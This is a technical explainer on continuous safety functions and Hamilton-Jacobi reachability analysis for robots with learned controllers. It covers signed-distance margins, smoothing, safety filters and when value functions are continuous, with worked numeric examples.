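# Continuous safety functions in reachability analysis for learned controllers

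## What is a continuous safety function?

Reachability analysis, a part of control theory, determines the states from which a machine can still avoid failure. It produces a safety function, which assigns a number to every state. The number is positive if the machine can still avoid failure and negative if it can't, and its size measures the margin or the shortfall. The function is continuous if its value never jumps between neighbouring states. Engineers have applied the method to automatic aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and the control of small drones (Bansal, Chen et al., *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, 2017). Much of the recent work concerns robots controlled by neural networks, which don't guarantee safety on their own.

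### States, margins and values

The *state* x of a system is the current information needed to predict its motion. For a car, this includes at least its position and speed. The *control* u is what the controller chooses, such as how hard to brake, within physical limits. The *disturbance* d is any bounded influence that the controller does not choose. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) counts wind gusts, hostile agents and unmodelled friction as disturbances. The *dynamics* ẋ = f(x, u, d) give the rate at which the state changes.

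The next step is to choose the *failure set*, the states that are safety violations in themselves, such as a collision. The *margin function* l(x) is a continuous function of the current state that is negative exactly on the failure set. For collisions, it is usually the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative for points inside the obstacle. Some papers reverse the sign. Ganai, Gao and Herbert's survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, uses positive values for violations, so its formulas need a change of sign to match the ones below.

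The margin describes a single instant, and whether the machine is safe depends on what comes after. The *safety value function* V(x) therefore looks along the whole path that starts at x:

V(x) = the largest value, over controls and against the worst disturbance, of the minimum of l(x(τ)) for 0 ≤ τ ≤ T.

The formula takes the smallest margin along a path over the horizon of T seconds. The controller maximizes this number and the disturbance minimizes it, as in a two-player game, and the result is V. The *safe set* consists of the states with V ≥ 0, from which the controller can avoid failure for the whole horizon. States with V < 0 form the *backward reachable tube*. The tube covers failure at any time within the horizon, whereas a backward reachable *set*, as Bansal and colleagues use the term, covers only failure at the final instant. In their example, two aircraft must stay at least five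 miles apart. The failure set contains the positions closer than that, and one aircraft supplies the control while the other supplies the disturbance.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a car drives straight at a wall. Its state has two parts, the distance p to the wall in metres and the speed of approach v in metres per second. Its brakes can reduce the speed by at most b metres per second in each second. Failure means p < 0, so the margin is simply l = p. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, solves this problem in closed form, and the steps are short. Under full braking the car stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres, and no other control stops it sooner. The closest it has to come to the wall is therefore

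V = p − v²/(2b) for v above 0,

and V = p if the car stands still or moves away. With p = 30 and b = 8 the numbers are as follows.

| Speed v (m/s) | Margin l (m) | Braking distance (m) | Value V (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 6.25 | 23.75 |
| 20 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 24 | 30 | 36 | −6 |

At 20 m/s the car can stop with 5 metres to spare. At 24 m/s it needs 6 metres more than it has, and it hits the wall at almost 10 m/s even with the brakes fully on. The margin is 30 in both cases, so it does not distinguish speeds at which the car can stop in time from speeds at which it can't. The threshold between them is √(2bp), about 21.9 m/s.

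V never exceeds l, because the path includes its starting point. Derajić treats the difference l − V as a separate quantity, which measures how much of the current distance the system will lose because of its dynamics. For the car, this is the braking distance.

The value depends on both the horizon and the disturbance. Under full braking, the car at 24 m/s covers 20 metres in the next second and is still 10 metres short of the wall, so a calculation with T = 1 gives +10. The value turns negative only once the horizon passes about 1.8 seconds, when the car hits the wall. For the disturbance, suppose a wet road can take away up to 2 of the 8 m/s² of braking. The worst case leaves b = 6, and the value for the car at 20 m/s drops from V = 5 to V = −3.3.

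Checking only the current margin can admit states that end in collision and can also interfere with motion that was never at risk, as Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) point out in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*. The car at 24 m/s is an example of the first error, and a car creeping into a parking space is an example of the second. Vats and colleagues compute the value of one fixed policy by following its path and recording the smallest margin, while V as defined above assumes the best possible control. The two values can differ greatly. If the car's policy never brakes, its value is negative at any approach speed, although V is 5 at 20 m/s.

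A state can also be doomed before it fails in tasks where there is no obvious distance to measure. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm picks up an open bag of sweets. Once the arm yanks the bottom of the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill whatever the arm does next, even though no spill is visible yet.

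Avoiding failure is often only half of the task, since a car that never leaves the garage is perfectly safe. The *reach-avoid set* holds the states from which the controller can reach a target without entering the failure set on the way. Its definition needs a second continuous function r(x), positive on the target. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, score a path by

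the maximum over s of min{ r(x(s)), the minimum of l(x(τ)) for τ ≤ s }.

For each possible arrival time s, the expression in braces is the smaller of two numbers: how far inside the target the system is at time s, and its smallest safety margin up to then. The maximum selects the best arrival time. Under the best control and the worst disturbance, the system can reach the target safely if the score is positive and cannot if it is negative. Events after arrival don't affect the score, so a car that speeds through its parking bay and then hits a wall still counts as successful unless the designer makes low speed part of the target.

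### What continuity buys

A yes/no label on every state could record the same safe set. Bansal and colleagues describe replacing the label with a number as turning a "game of kind", which has only two outcomes, into a "game of degree", which standard optimal control methods can solve. The number also has practical uses, as the car example shows.

One advantage of a continuous safety function is that it gives a graded warning. At a steady 20 m/s, the car's value V falls by 20 metres every second, so V = 5 means the car has a quarter of a second left before it must brake. A binary label stays "safe" until that moment and then changes to "unsafe".

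The slope of V also gives a direction in which to correct. At 20 m/s, V falls by v/b = 2.5 metres for each extra metre per second, so slowing by 1 m/s raises V by about as much as adding 2.5 metres of road. The margin does not change with speed, and a label is constant everywhere except at the boundary, where it jumps.

The value can also be used to calculate how much error in the measured state is tolerable. If the speedometer shows 20 m/s, the calculated value is V = 5. If the true speed is 21 m/s, the true value is 2.4 and the car can still stop. At 22 m/s, the value is −0.25 and it cannot. A calculated value of 5 therefore covers speed errors of up to about 1.9 m/s, which can't be worked out from the label alone.

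Lastly, a neural network can fit a continuous function, since ordinary networks compute continuous functions of their inputs and are trained using gradients. A network has to approximate a jump with a steep ramp, and steepness causes problems even when the function is technically continuous. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports this problem for margins obtained from classifiers, which change almost like a step at the edge of the failure set.

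Continuity is thus the weakest of three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Continuous: √|x| has no jumps, but it becomes infinitely steep at 0.
- Lipschitz: |x| never changes by more than its input does, so its Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of output change to input change) is 1, but it has a kink at 0.
- Differentiable: x² has a definite slope at every point, including 0.

A differentiable function may not be Lipschitz. For example, x² grows steeper without limit. The car's value function is also not Lipschitz over all speeds, because its slope in speed is v/b, which stays below 5 for speeds under 40 m/s but has no upper bound. Derajić notes that signed distances are Lipschitz everywhere, whereas value functions are in general only locally Lipschitz, meaning Lipschitz near each point with a constant that may vary. Value functions can also have kinks. If a car can dodge an obstacle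 on either side, its value function has a kink where the better side changes from left to right.

Lipschitz continuity, unlike continuity alone, gives an explicit bound on how much an error in the measured state can change V. If V has Lipschitz constant L and the measured state is off by at most ε, the computed value is within Lε of the true one.

### Where learning enters

The *nominal controller* is the one that pursues the task, and it may be unsafe. In current robotics it is often a policy learned from demonstrations or by trial and error. Borquez and Fisac argue in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) that such a policy fails without warning. It is reliable on inputs that resemble its training data, but it still issues actions on other inputs, and nothing in those actions shows that the input was unfamiliar.

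Borquez and Fisac's simulated racing policy had trained on tracks with gentle corners, and it crashed in 45 of 60 laps on tracks with sharp ones. They then added a safety filter, which checks each action and changes it when safety requires. With the filter, the car never crashed as long as the tyres gripped as well as in the filter's model. When they lowered the friction without adjusting the filter, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the filter at its least cautious setting, and in all 60 without the filter.

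Robot arms show a similar drop in performance when conditions differ from the test bench. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies that turn camera images and written instructions into motion. The policies completed 79 to 97 per cent of undisturbed trials, but only 40 to 63 per cent under disturbances such as a partly blocked view or delayed commands. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changes only the robot's own hardware and set-up, for instance with a shifted camera or worn gripper pads. The pooled success rate of nine policies fell from 93 to 51 per cent at its strongest setting. Both benchmarks count finished tasks, and a robot can fail a task without hurting anyone, so these figures measure unreliability, not danger. They still give reason to doubt that a good test record could replace an outside check.

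The check may also contain learned parts. Learning can be used at four points in total, and the damage from an error depends on where it occurs. An error in the nominal controller does the least damage. If the rest is correct, a bad policy makes the filter intervene more often, which wastes time and reduces comfort.

The value function is harder to get right. The classical method stores V on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at six. Neural networks can handle larger systems, and Derajić trained them for systems with up to 13 state variables. The network for V is usually paired with a *fallback policy*, the controller that maximises the safety value and takes over when needed. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, learned such a pair from camera and laser-scanner data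 and used it to correct the velocity commands sent to a walking humanoid robot. A separate learned controller moved the robot's legs. A small error in V can be serious where V is near zero, because it can change the sign. If the network returns +1 where the true value is −1, the brakes come on too late to help.

If the dynamics model is wrong, even a correct calculation describes a different system from the real one. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a safe set computed from an inaccurate model can contain unsafe states. This can happen with the car on the wet road if the model uses b = 8 and the road allows only 6. An established remedy is to treat the model error as a disturbance and estimate its size from data. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) instead builds the safe set directly from data,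 without a model, and its uncertainty grows where observations are scarce.

Neither remedy is automatic when the dynamics are a *world model*, a network that predicts what a robot's sensors will show after each action. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The existing safety filters they tested on this model overestimated how safe the car was, and the car hit an obstacle.

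Finally, the margin can itself be learned. Nakamura and colleagues had no formula for spilled sweets, so they trained a classifier on examples of safe and failed scenes and used its output as l. The classifier works on the *latent state*, the internal vector that a world model uses to represent what the sensors show. Of the four errors, an error in the learned margin is the hardest to detect from the rest of the calculation. V is built from the margins along a path, so if l gives a positive score to some kind of failure, that failure does not show up in V, even if the dynamics and the optimisation are exact.

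## How is a set of failures turned into a continuous margin?

The failure set determines only the sign of the margin l(x), so the designer has to choose its size at each state. Signed distance is the usual choice because, as Bansal and colleagues note, it is available for every failure set.

### Signed distance

Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, define the signed distance s(x) to a failure set F in two parts:

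- outside F, s(x) is the smallest distance from x to any point of F;
- inside F, s(x) is minus the smallest distance from x to any point outside F.

For a round pillar with centre c and radius r, this gives s(x) = |x − c| − r. The Lipschitz constant is 1, and the proof takes two lines:

- If x and y both lie outside F, then |x − z| ≤ |x − y| + |y − z| for every z in F, so s(x) ≤ |x − y| + s(y). Exchanging x and y, or F and its complement, covers every other pair on the same side.
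- If x lies outside and y inside, the line between them crosses the boundary at some point b, so s(x) − s(y) ≤ |x − b| + |b − y| = |x − y|.

Wherever s has a gradient, the gradient has length 1. *Generalized Morse Theory of Distance Functions to Surfaces for Persistent Homology* (2023) gives this property under its usual name, the eikonal equation. It holds because a step straight towards the nearest boundary point changes the distance by the full length of the step, so the gradient's length is at least 1, and the Lipschitz bound keeps it from being more than 1.

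The signed distance has a gradient at a point outside the set exactly when that point has a unique nearest boundary point, according to *Total curvature and the isoperimetric inequality in Cartan-Hadamard manifolds* (2019). Kinks therefore occur at points equally near two parts of the boundary. In a corridor with walls at y = 0 and y = 4 metres, the signed distance is the smaller of y and 4 − y. Its slope switches from +1 to −1 on the centre line, where the distance peaks at 2 metres. A single convex obstacle causes no kinks in the free space around it, because every point outside it has just one nearest point on it.

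A robot can easily end up on a kink, even though kinks take up no volume. A safety filter that follows the gradient pushes the robot to the right on one side of the corridor's centre line and to the left on the other. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (Bahati, Bena and Ames, 2025) reports simulations of a robot controlled through its acceleration. With signed distance as the margin, the robot's path oscillated where the slope flipped. The path did not oscillate with a smooth margin, which is described below.

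### Rescaling and clipping

Suppose the designer replaces l with φ(l), where φ is continuous, never decreases and always has the same sign as its argument. V is built from l by taking minima and maxima, which depend only on the order of the values. φ preserves that order, so the new value function is φ(V). Since φ(V) has the same sign as V, the safe set stays the same.

Clipping is the most common case. Akametalu and colleagues use

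l(x) = min(max(s(x), −L), L),

which cuts the signed distance off at −L and L. They do this because a computer solves the problem over a fixed region, and they usually set L to the largest magnitude that occurs there. The theory also needs a bound: Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*, assume bounded margins in their proofs, and the discounted formulations of a later section use L as a fixed reference. Clipping never increases the difference between two numbers, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 1.

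For the car 30 metres from the wall, clipping at L = 10 turns the values at 0, 10, 20 and 24 m/s into 10, 10, 5 and −6. The signs are the same, but the function is now flat between 0 and 10 m/s, so its gradient there no longer shows that slower is safer. A smaller L also gives less warning. At a steady 20 m/s, the value starts to fall 0.5 seconds before the last moment to brake if L = 10, but only 0.05 seconds before it if L = 1.

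The slope at the boundary matters even more for learning. The function l³ has the same sign as l everywhere, but it is flat at zero. If a network fits V³ with an error of 0.001, it can get the sign wrong up to 0.1 metres from the boundary. The same error in V can change the sign only within a millimetre of the boundary. Bahati and colleagues rule out flat margins like l³ by requiring a nonzero gradient wherever the margin is zero. Margins trained from labels are often too steep at the boundary instead.

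The safe set is the same for every bounded, continuous margin with the right sign, even if the margins are not rescalings of each other. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) proves this under two conditions that earlier versions of the theorem often omitted. First, the failure set must include its boundary, so that V = 0 counts as unsafe. Second, for each state and control, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set.

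Their counterexample has a gap in the disturbance's permitted values. A point moves forward at constant speed towards a single forbidden spot. Its sideways velocity is a + b, where the control a can be anything from −1 to 1 and the disturbance b must be exactly −1 or 1. V is zero for a point heading straight at the spot, as if the disturbance could hold it on course. But if the control stays at 0, either permitted b pushes the point to one side, and the control can then steer further that way and miss the spot. Such cases arise only where V is exactly 0. This text counts those states as safe, and a small positive threshold avoids the question.

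### Several ways to fail

Most machines can fail in more than one way. If any one violation counts as failure, the failure set is a union and the margin is the *minimum* of the separate margins, which is negative whenever one of them is. If failure requires all the violations at once, the failure set is an intersection and the margin is the *maximum*.

Safety margins in air traffic control can combine a maximum and a minimum. Margellos and Lygeros describe the protected zone around an aircraft as a cylinder with a radius of 5 nautical miles and a height of 2,000 feet. A second aircraft violates the zone only if it is too close both horizontally and vertically, so the margin is the larger of the horizontal separation minus 5 nautical miles and the vertical separation minus 1,000 feet. With a third aircraft nearby, the first aircraft's margin is the smaller of two such maxima, one for each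 of the other aircraft.

Taking a minimum or maximum preserves the Lipschitz constant, as *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) points out, but the result may not be a true distance. For example, suppose a point is 3 metres beyond the right side of a rectangular obstacle and 4 metres above its top. The rectangle is an intersection of four half-planes, so the margin is the maximum of their signed distances, 4 metres, but the nearest corner is 5 metres away. *DDFEM* (2025), a paper on a software package for simulation on complex shapes, notes that this error grows with distance from the boundary.

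The minimum is exact outside all the obstacles, since the nearest obstacle determines the distance, but it can be wrong where obstacles overlap. If two obstacles are the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, the point 1.5 is 0.5 deep in each but 1.5 deep in their union.

Both errors make the value too small in magnitude. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 and the right zero set never overestimates the distance to the boundary, so the error is conservative in free space. *ICAD* (2026) uses this bound to rule out whole blocks of space from a single value. If a designer requires l ≥ 1 around the rectangle, the clearance is 1 metre along the sides and up to 1.41 metres at the corners. If the exact clearance matters, *Refining and Repairing Signed Distance Data With Global Consistency* (2026) describes a way to turn such functions back into true signed distances.

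Some requirements mix the two operations, such as "at least three of these five conditions must hold". The third-largest of the five margins has the right sign, but writing the rule with "and" and "or" takes ten combinations of three conditions. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) handles such rules with only the original constraints and still protects the exact safe set.

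When margins are combined by taking their minimum, the choice of units affects which constraint appears more urgent. Suppose a walking robot must stay clear of a wall and must not tilt by more than 0.5 radians. If it has 0.3 metres to spare at the wall and 0.2 radians to spare in tilt, the minimum is 0.2, and tilt appears more urgent. In degrees, the tilt margin is 11.5, and the wall appears more urgent. The safe set is the same in both cases, because multiplying one margin by a factor c above 1 puts the new combined margin between the original margin l and cl. The new value therefore lies between the original value V and cV and has the same sign as V.

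The choice does change the gradient, and therefore which constraint a filter corrects first. It also affects what a network learns, because errors in constraints with large values dominate the training loss. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, suggest passing each margin through an increasing function such as tanh, which keeps every margin between −1 and 1.

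### Smoothing the margin

The *soft minimum* replaces the minimum of m margins by a function without kinks:

softmin = −(1/k) ln Σ exp(−k l_i).

The parameter k > 0 sets the sharpness. To find the error, let l_min be the true minimum and compare the sum with its largest term, exp(−k l_min). The sum is at least that term and at most m times it. Taking logarithms and dividing by −k gives

l_min − ln(m)/k ≤ softmin ≤ l_min.

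For margins 1.0 and 1.2 with k = 10, the soft minimum is 1.0 − ln(1 + e⁻²)/10, or about 0.987. The error is 0.013, well below the bound of ln(2)/10 ≈ 0.069, which is reached only when the two margins are equal. *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) notes that with more than one margin the soft minimum is strictly less than the true minimum. Using it therefore classifies some safe states as unsafe, but never an unsafe state as safe.

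Molnar and Ames show that the smoothed function's slope is a weighted average of the separate slopes. In the example the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A weighted average cannot be steeper than the steepest slope in it, so the Lipschitz bound still holds. In the 4-metre corridor with k = 10, the slope changes from 0.96 to −0.96 over a strip 40 centimetres wide. With k = 100 the strip is 4 centimetres wide, and the change is almost as abrupt as the original kink. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a small k is conservative and a large k gives large derivatives near the old kinks. For distances, the first derivative stays within 1 and the second derivative grows with k.

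The error also grows with the number of constraints, which matters when every point of a laser scan supplies one. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) gives an example in which a soft minimum with a sharpness of 2 misrepresents a robot's safety. At that sharpness, if 100 scan points all lay 2 metres from a robot's body, the soft minimum would be 2 − ln(100)/2 ≈ −0.3, as if the robot had collided. Multiplying the margins together also gives a smooth function, but the product is positive when two constraints are violated, so the robot would appear safe.

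*Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) combines smooth clipping with the soft minimum. In the notation used here, its margin is −(L/k) ln Σ exp(−k tanh(l_i/L)). The tanh limits how much clearance a distant obstacle can contribute, so with m obstacles the margin is always below L(1 − ln(m)/k). With k = 5, a map of 149 obstacles makes every state look unsafe, however far away the obstacles are.

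The *soft maximum*, (1/k) ln Σ exp(k l_i), exceeds the true maximum of m values by up to ln(m)/k, so it can give a positive margin to a failure state. Molnar and Ames subtract a buffer to compensate. They simulated a rectangular robot driving around a rectangular obstacle, with one constraint for each side. A buffer of ln(4)/k is always enough, but they chose ln(2)/k because only two sides meet at a corner, and the resulting boundary follows the corners closely. The other two sides still add a little to the soft maximum, so with k = 2 and a combined rectangle 2 metres on each side, the margin at a corner is about 9 millimetres too high. As k went to infinity in their simulation, the corner became sharp again and the velocity command jumped, which real motors cannot reproduce accurately.

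Another way to smooth a margin is to replace its value at x by the average over all points within a radius ε. The margin at each of those points differs from l(x) by at most ε times the Lipschitz constant, so the average does too. The average can be lower or higher than l(x). On the corridor's centre line, averaging across ±0.2 metres lowers the margin from 2 to 1.9, which is conservative. In the middle of a partition 0.1 metres thick, it raises the margin from −0.05 to +0.05, so the safety function no longer marks the partition as a failure.

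A threshold compensates for errors like this. If an approximate margin differs from the true one by at most e at every state, its minimum along any path also differs by at most e, and so does V. Accepting only states whose computed value is at least e therefore excludes every unsafe state. With e = 0.2, the averaged partition is again classified as unsafe. How much the threshold restricts motion depends on the situation. For the car 30 metres from the wall, it lowers the highest safe speed only from 21.9 to 21.8 m/s, but it prevents a robot with 0.15 metres to spare on each side of a doorway from going through.

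Bahati and colleagues avoid kinks by computing the margin h from Poisson's equation instead of from distance. They set h to zero on every obstacle surface and solve Δh = f, with f negative, in the free space between. Δh is the sum of the second derivatives of h, so a negative f makes h bulge upwards, which keeps it positive away from the obstacles. In the 4-metre corridor with f = −1/2, the solution is h = y(4 − y)/4. Like the signed distance, it is zero at the walls and has slope 1 there, but it is smooth in the middle. Its value in the middle is 1, although the walls are 2 metres away.

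The value is no longer a clearance in metres, so a threshold on it does not guarantee a fixed distance, but the designer can choose a different slope at each obstacle. In simulations by Bahati and colleagues, this helped the robot avoid getting stuck where the filter and the task cancelled out. *VLPSA* (2026) applies the same construction to robots controlled by learned policies.

### Smoothing the filter's response

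Even with a smooth margin, a filter can produce abrupt commands if it switches on suddenly. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, study this problem for robots that sense obstacles only within a range δ. Their filters start from the usual condition for a *control barrier function*, which lets the margin h fall at a rate of at most α(h). Because α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, the allowed rate decreases as the robot gets closer to failure.

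Smaili and Berkane's first filter multiplies this condition by a gate, a smooth function that is 1 near the obstacle and 0 beyond the sensing range δ. Multiplying an inequality by a positive number doesn't change it, so the condition applies in full as soon as the gate is above zero. For example, if a robot heads for an obstacle at 3 m/s, with δ = 2 metres and α(h) = h, it may keep its speed just outside 2 metres but must slow to 2 m/s just inside. They state that this control is Lipschitz, but that can only be true if the nominal command already meets the condition at the edge of the sensing range.

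Their second filter removes the jump by multiplying the correction itself by 1 − 3(h/δ)² + 2(h/δ)³, which rises smoothly from 0 at the edge of the range to 1 at the obstacle. A second factor of the same kind phases in the correction as the nominal command comes close to breaking the condition. This factor equals 1 throughout the example.

| Distance h (m) | Speed with the gated condition (m/s) | Speed with the smooth filter (m/s) |
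|---|---|---|
| just over 2 | 3 | 3 |
| just under 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smooth filter lets the robot approach the obstacle faster and do more of its braking late. The speed still reaches zero at the obstacle, so a robot that follows velocity commands instantly never hits it. A robot that takes some distance to stop needs extra room.

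Because the command has a derivative, a lower-level controller can anticipate changes in it. Smaili and Berkane simulated a drone moving in a vertical plane and tracking the filtered velocity around a round obstacle. When the controller used the derivative, the drone tracked well with attitude gains of 2 and 2 and a velocity gain of 1. Comparable tracking without the derivative required gains of 150, 10 and 10, and gains that high also amplify disturbances.

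## When is the safety value function continuous?

The safety value function V can be discontinuous even when the margin is continuous, because V also depends on the system's future trajectory, which can differ greatly between neighbouring states. If the margin and the dynamics are Lipschitz, V is continuous over a finite horizon, although it can become extremely steep. Over an infinite horizon, V can be discontinuous even under these conditions.

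### What each player knows

V is the outcome of a game, so its definition depends on what each player knows about the other's choices. Suppose a robot is 1 metre from a wall and its distance to the wall changes at the rate |u − d| − 1/2, where u and d both lie between −1 and 1. If the disturbance can match u at every instant, the distance shrinks by half a metre per second. If the control can respond to d instead, it can always keep |u − d| at least 1, so the distance grows by at least half a metre per second. With a horizon of 4 seconds, V is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second.

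The standard definition gives the disturbance this advantage but no knowledge of the future. A *strategy* δ assigns a disturbance signal to every control signal. It is *nonanticipative* if, whenever two control signals agree up to some time, the two responses also agree up to that time. The value is then

V(x) = inf over δ, sup over u, of the minimum of l(x(τ)) for 0 ≤ τ ≤ T.

Here inf and sup are the smallest and largest values that the players can approach but may not attain. Whether they attain them matters for states where V is exactly zero.

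Real controllers react to the measured state, which differs slightly from the nonanticipative strategies that Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) used in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*. They chose these strategies because state feedback is harder to turn into an equation. The disturbance has at least as much information as it would under state feedback, so this choice can lower V but not raise it. It can also be too pessimistic. If the disturbance represents an unknown but fixed quantity, such as a payload's mass, the game still allows that mass to change from one instant to the next.

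The order of play makes no difference whenever the dynamics are a sum of one term with the control and another with the disturbance, as Mitchell (2004) points out in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*. Many machines meet this condition, such as a drone whose motors and wind add separately to its acceleration.

### How steep V can get

Suppose the system starts from two states x and y under the same control and disturbance signals. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L_f in the state, the distance between the two paths grows at a rate of at most L_f times its current size. By Gronwall's lemma, the distance after τ seconds is at most exp(L_f τ)|x − y|. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L_l, the margins along the two paths differ by at most L_l exp(L_f T)|x − y| at every time up to T, and so do their minima.

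A strategy responds to control signals, so the disturbance can use the same one from either state. Taking the sup and the inf over the same signals and strategies can't widen the difference, which gives

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ L_l exp(L_f T) |x − y|.

Margellos and Lygeros prove Lipschitz continuity in this way for reach-avoid problems. They also show that if the state never moves faster than C, lengthening the horizon by one second changes the value by at most C times the margins' Lipschitz constant. V remains continuous under weaker assumptions. Hirsch and colleagues, in their work on unifying reachability tasks, require the dynamics to be Lipschitz only within each bounded region, as long as the speed grows at most linearly with the size of the state.

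The bound is often far too high. For the car approaching a wall, L_f = 1, so a 3-second horizon bounds the Lipschitz constant by e³ ≈ 20, but the true constant is about 3.2. A car too fast to stop within T seconds has V = p − vT + bT²/2, so an extra metre per second of speed lowers V by at most T metres. The finite horizon therefore limits the slope, whereas in the first section the slope v/b had no upper limit because the car always had time to stop.

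For some systems, V is no steeper than l however long the horizon. This is true of x' = −x + u because two paths under the same control approach each other.

### A value function that jumps

Changing one sign gives the system x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1. Like a pole tipping over, this system moves away from zero faster the further it is from zero, and beyond x = 1 the control is too weak to stop it. Failure is defined as x > 2, and the margin is l = 2 − x, clipped at ±10.

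For x ≤ 1, the control u = −1 keeps x from rising. The smallest margin is the one at the start, so V = l. For x above 1, the same control is still the best available, but it only slows the escape: x(τ) = 1 + (x − 1)e^τ. The smallest margin now comes at the end of the horizon, and

V = 1 − (x − 1)e^T, until clipping stops it at −10.

| Horizon T (s) | Steepness of V just above x = 1 | V at x = 1.01 | x at which V = 0 |
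|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 148 | −0.48 | 1.007 |
| 10 | 22,026 | −10 | 1.00005 |
| infinite | jump | −10 | none |

Both Lipschitz constants are 1 here, so the steepness e^T equals the bound, and no smaller bound can hold for all systems. As T goes to infinity, V converges to 1 at x = 1 and to −10 at every larger x.

The sign of the limit is still correct, but V loses most of the practical benefits of a continuous function. It gives no graded warning, because it never comes close to zero. Accepting only states with V ≥ 0.5 doesn't help either, because this still allows x = 1, where the smallest push to the right leads to failure. The jump would remain without clipping, because the values above x = 1 would then decrease without bound.

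An infinite horizon doesn't always make the value function discontinuous. The car's worst moment comes when it stops, after v/b seconds, so over any bounded range of speeds a long enough finite horizon gives the same values as an infinite one. Continuity can fail when neighbouring paths have unlimited time to separate before the worst moment. Discounting later margins is one way to restore continuity, but it changes the values.

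### Measuring time instead of margin

An older approach computes how long the system takes to fail when the controller delays failure as long as possible. This *minimum-time function* can jump even for simple systems. For example, when the car is 30 metres from the wall with b = 8 and moving just above the threshold speed of 21.9 m/s, it hits the wall after about 2.7 seconds of full braking. As the speed drops below the threshold, the time jumps to infinity because the car never hits the wall, while V passes smoothly through zero.

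Mitchell and colleagues trace such jumps to systems that are not *small-time controllable*. A system has this property if, from every state, it can reach all neighbouring states in arbitrarily little time while staying nearby. A moving car lacks it because it can't hold its position. The jumps often lie on the boundary of the backward reachable tube, where accuracy matters most. The minimum-time function is also constant outside the tube, so it can't help a controller that is still safe stay safe.

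### Approximating a jump

Sometimes the task itself makes the value discontinuous. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, study soft limits, which a machine may break for a while, such as a helicopter engine's torque limit during a forced landing. The system must reach its target without breaking any hard constraint. It may exceed the soft limit for a total of at most Q seconds, where the designer chooses Q, but must be back within it on arrival.

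The augmented state includes the remaining time budget, which starts at Q and falls by one second per second while the system violates the soft limit. The rate of decrease jumps from zero at the limit to its full value just beyond it, so the dynamics are discontinuous. The Gronwall argument therefore fails, and the value function is not continuous.

The remedy is to let the rate at which the budget is used rise gradually, from 0 at the limit to 1 at a depth ε beyond it. Each ε > 0 then gives a Lipschitz value function, and these functions converge to the true value at every state as ε shrinks. With the sign convention used here, they approach it from above, so each approximation is too optimistic. Suppose a car has a budget of 5 seconds above a soft speed limit but has to drive 0.2 m/s above it for 10 seconds. It exceeds its budget by 5 seconds, but with ε = 1 m/s the smoothed rate is only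 0.2, so the calculation counts 2 seconds and leaves 3 in the budget.

Mballo and colleagues correct for this by accepting a state only if its smoothed value is at least a bound on the time that the system may have to spend in the layer of depth ε. For the car, this bound is 10 seconds, so a value of 3 or less is not enough. The accepted set never contains a state that lacks the required budget, and the volume of wrongly rejected states goes to zero as ε does, except possibly for states whose value is exactly zero. If Q = 0, the sign is right for every ε without a correction, because any violation uses budget that the system doesn't have.

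A closer approximation is also steeper. If the soft constraint's margin is a signed distance, the budgets left on two neighbouring paths can differ by up to T exp(L_f T)/ε times the distance between their starting points, a factor that grows as ε shrinks.

### From the game to an equation

The definition of V involves every possible signal and strategy, far too many to search. *Dynamic programming* replaces this search with a series of short steps. Write V(x, t) for the value when the clock reads t and the horizon still ends at T, so that V(x, T) = l(x). The minimum over the whole path is the smaller of two minima, one over the next h seconds and one over the rest. Under best play, the second is the value at the state where the first part ends:

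V(x, t) = inf over δ, sup over u, of min{ the minimum of l(x(τ)) for t ≤ τ ≤ t + h, V(x(t + h), t + h) }.

Margellos and Lygeros prove their version by joining two nearly optimal strategies, one for the first h seconds and one for the remaining time. The combined strategy is still nonanticipative, and they can make its gap from the optimum as small as they like.

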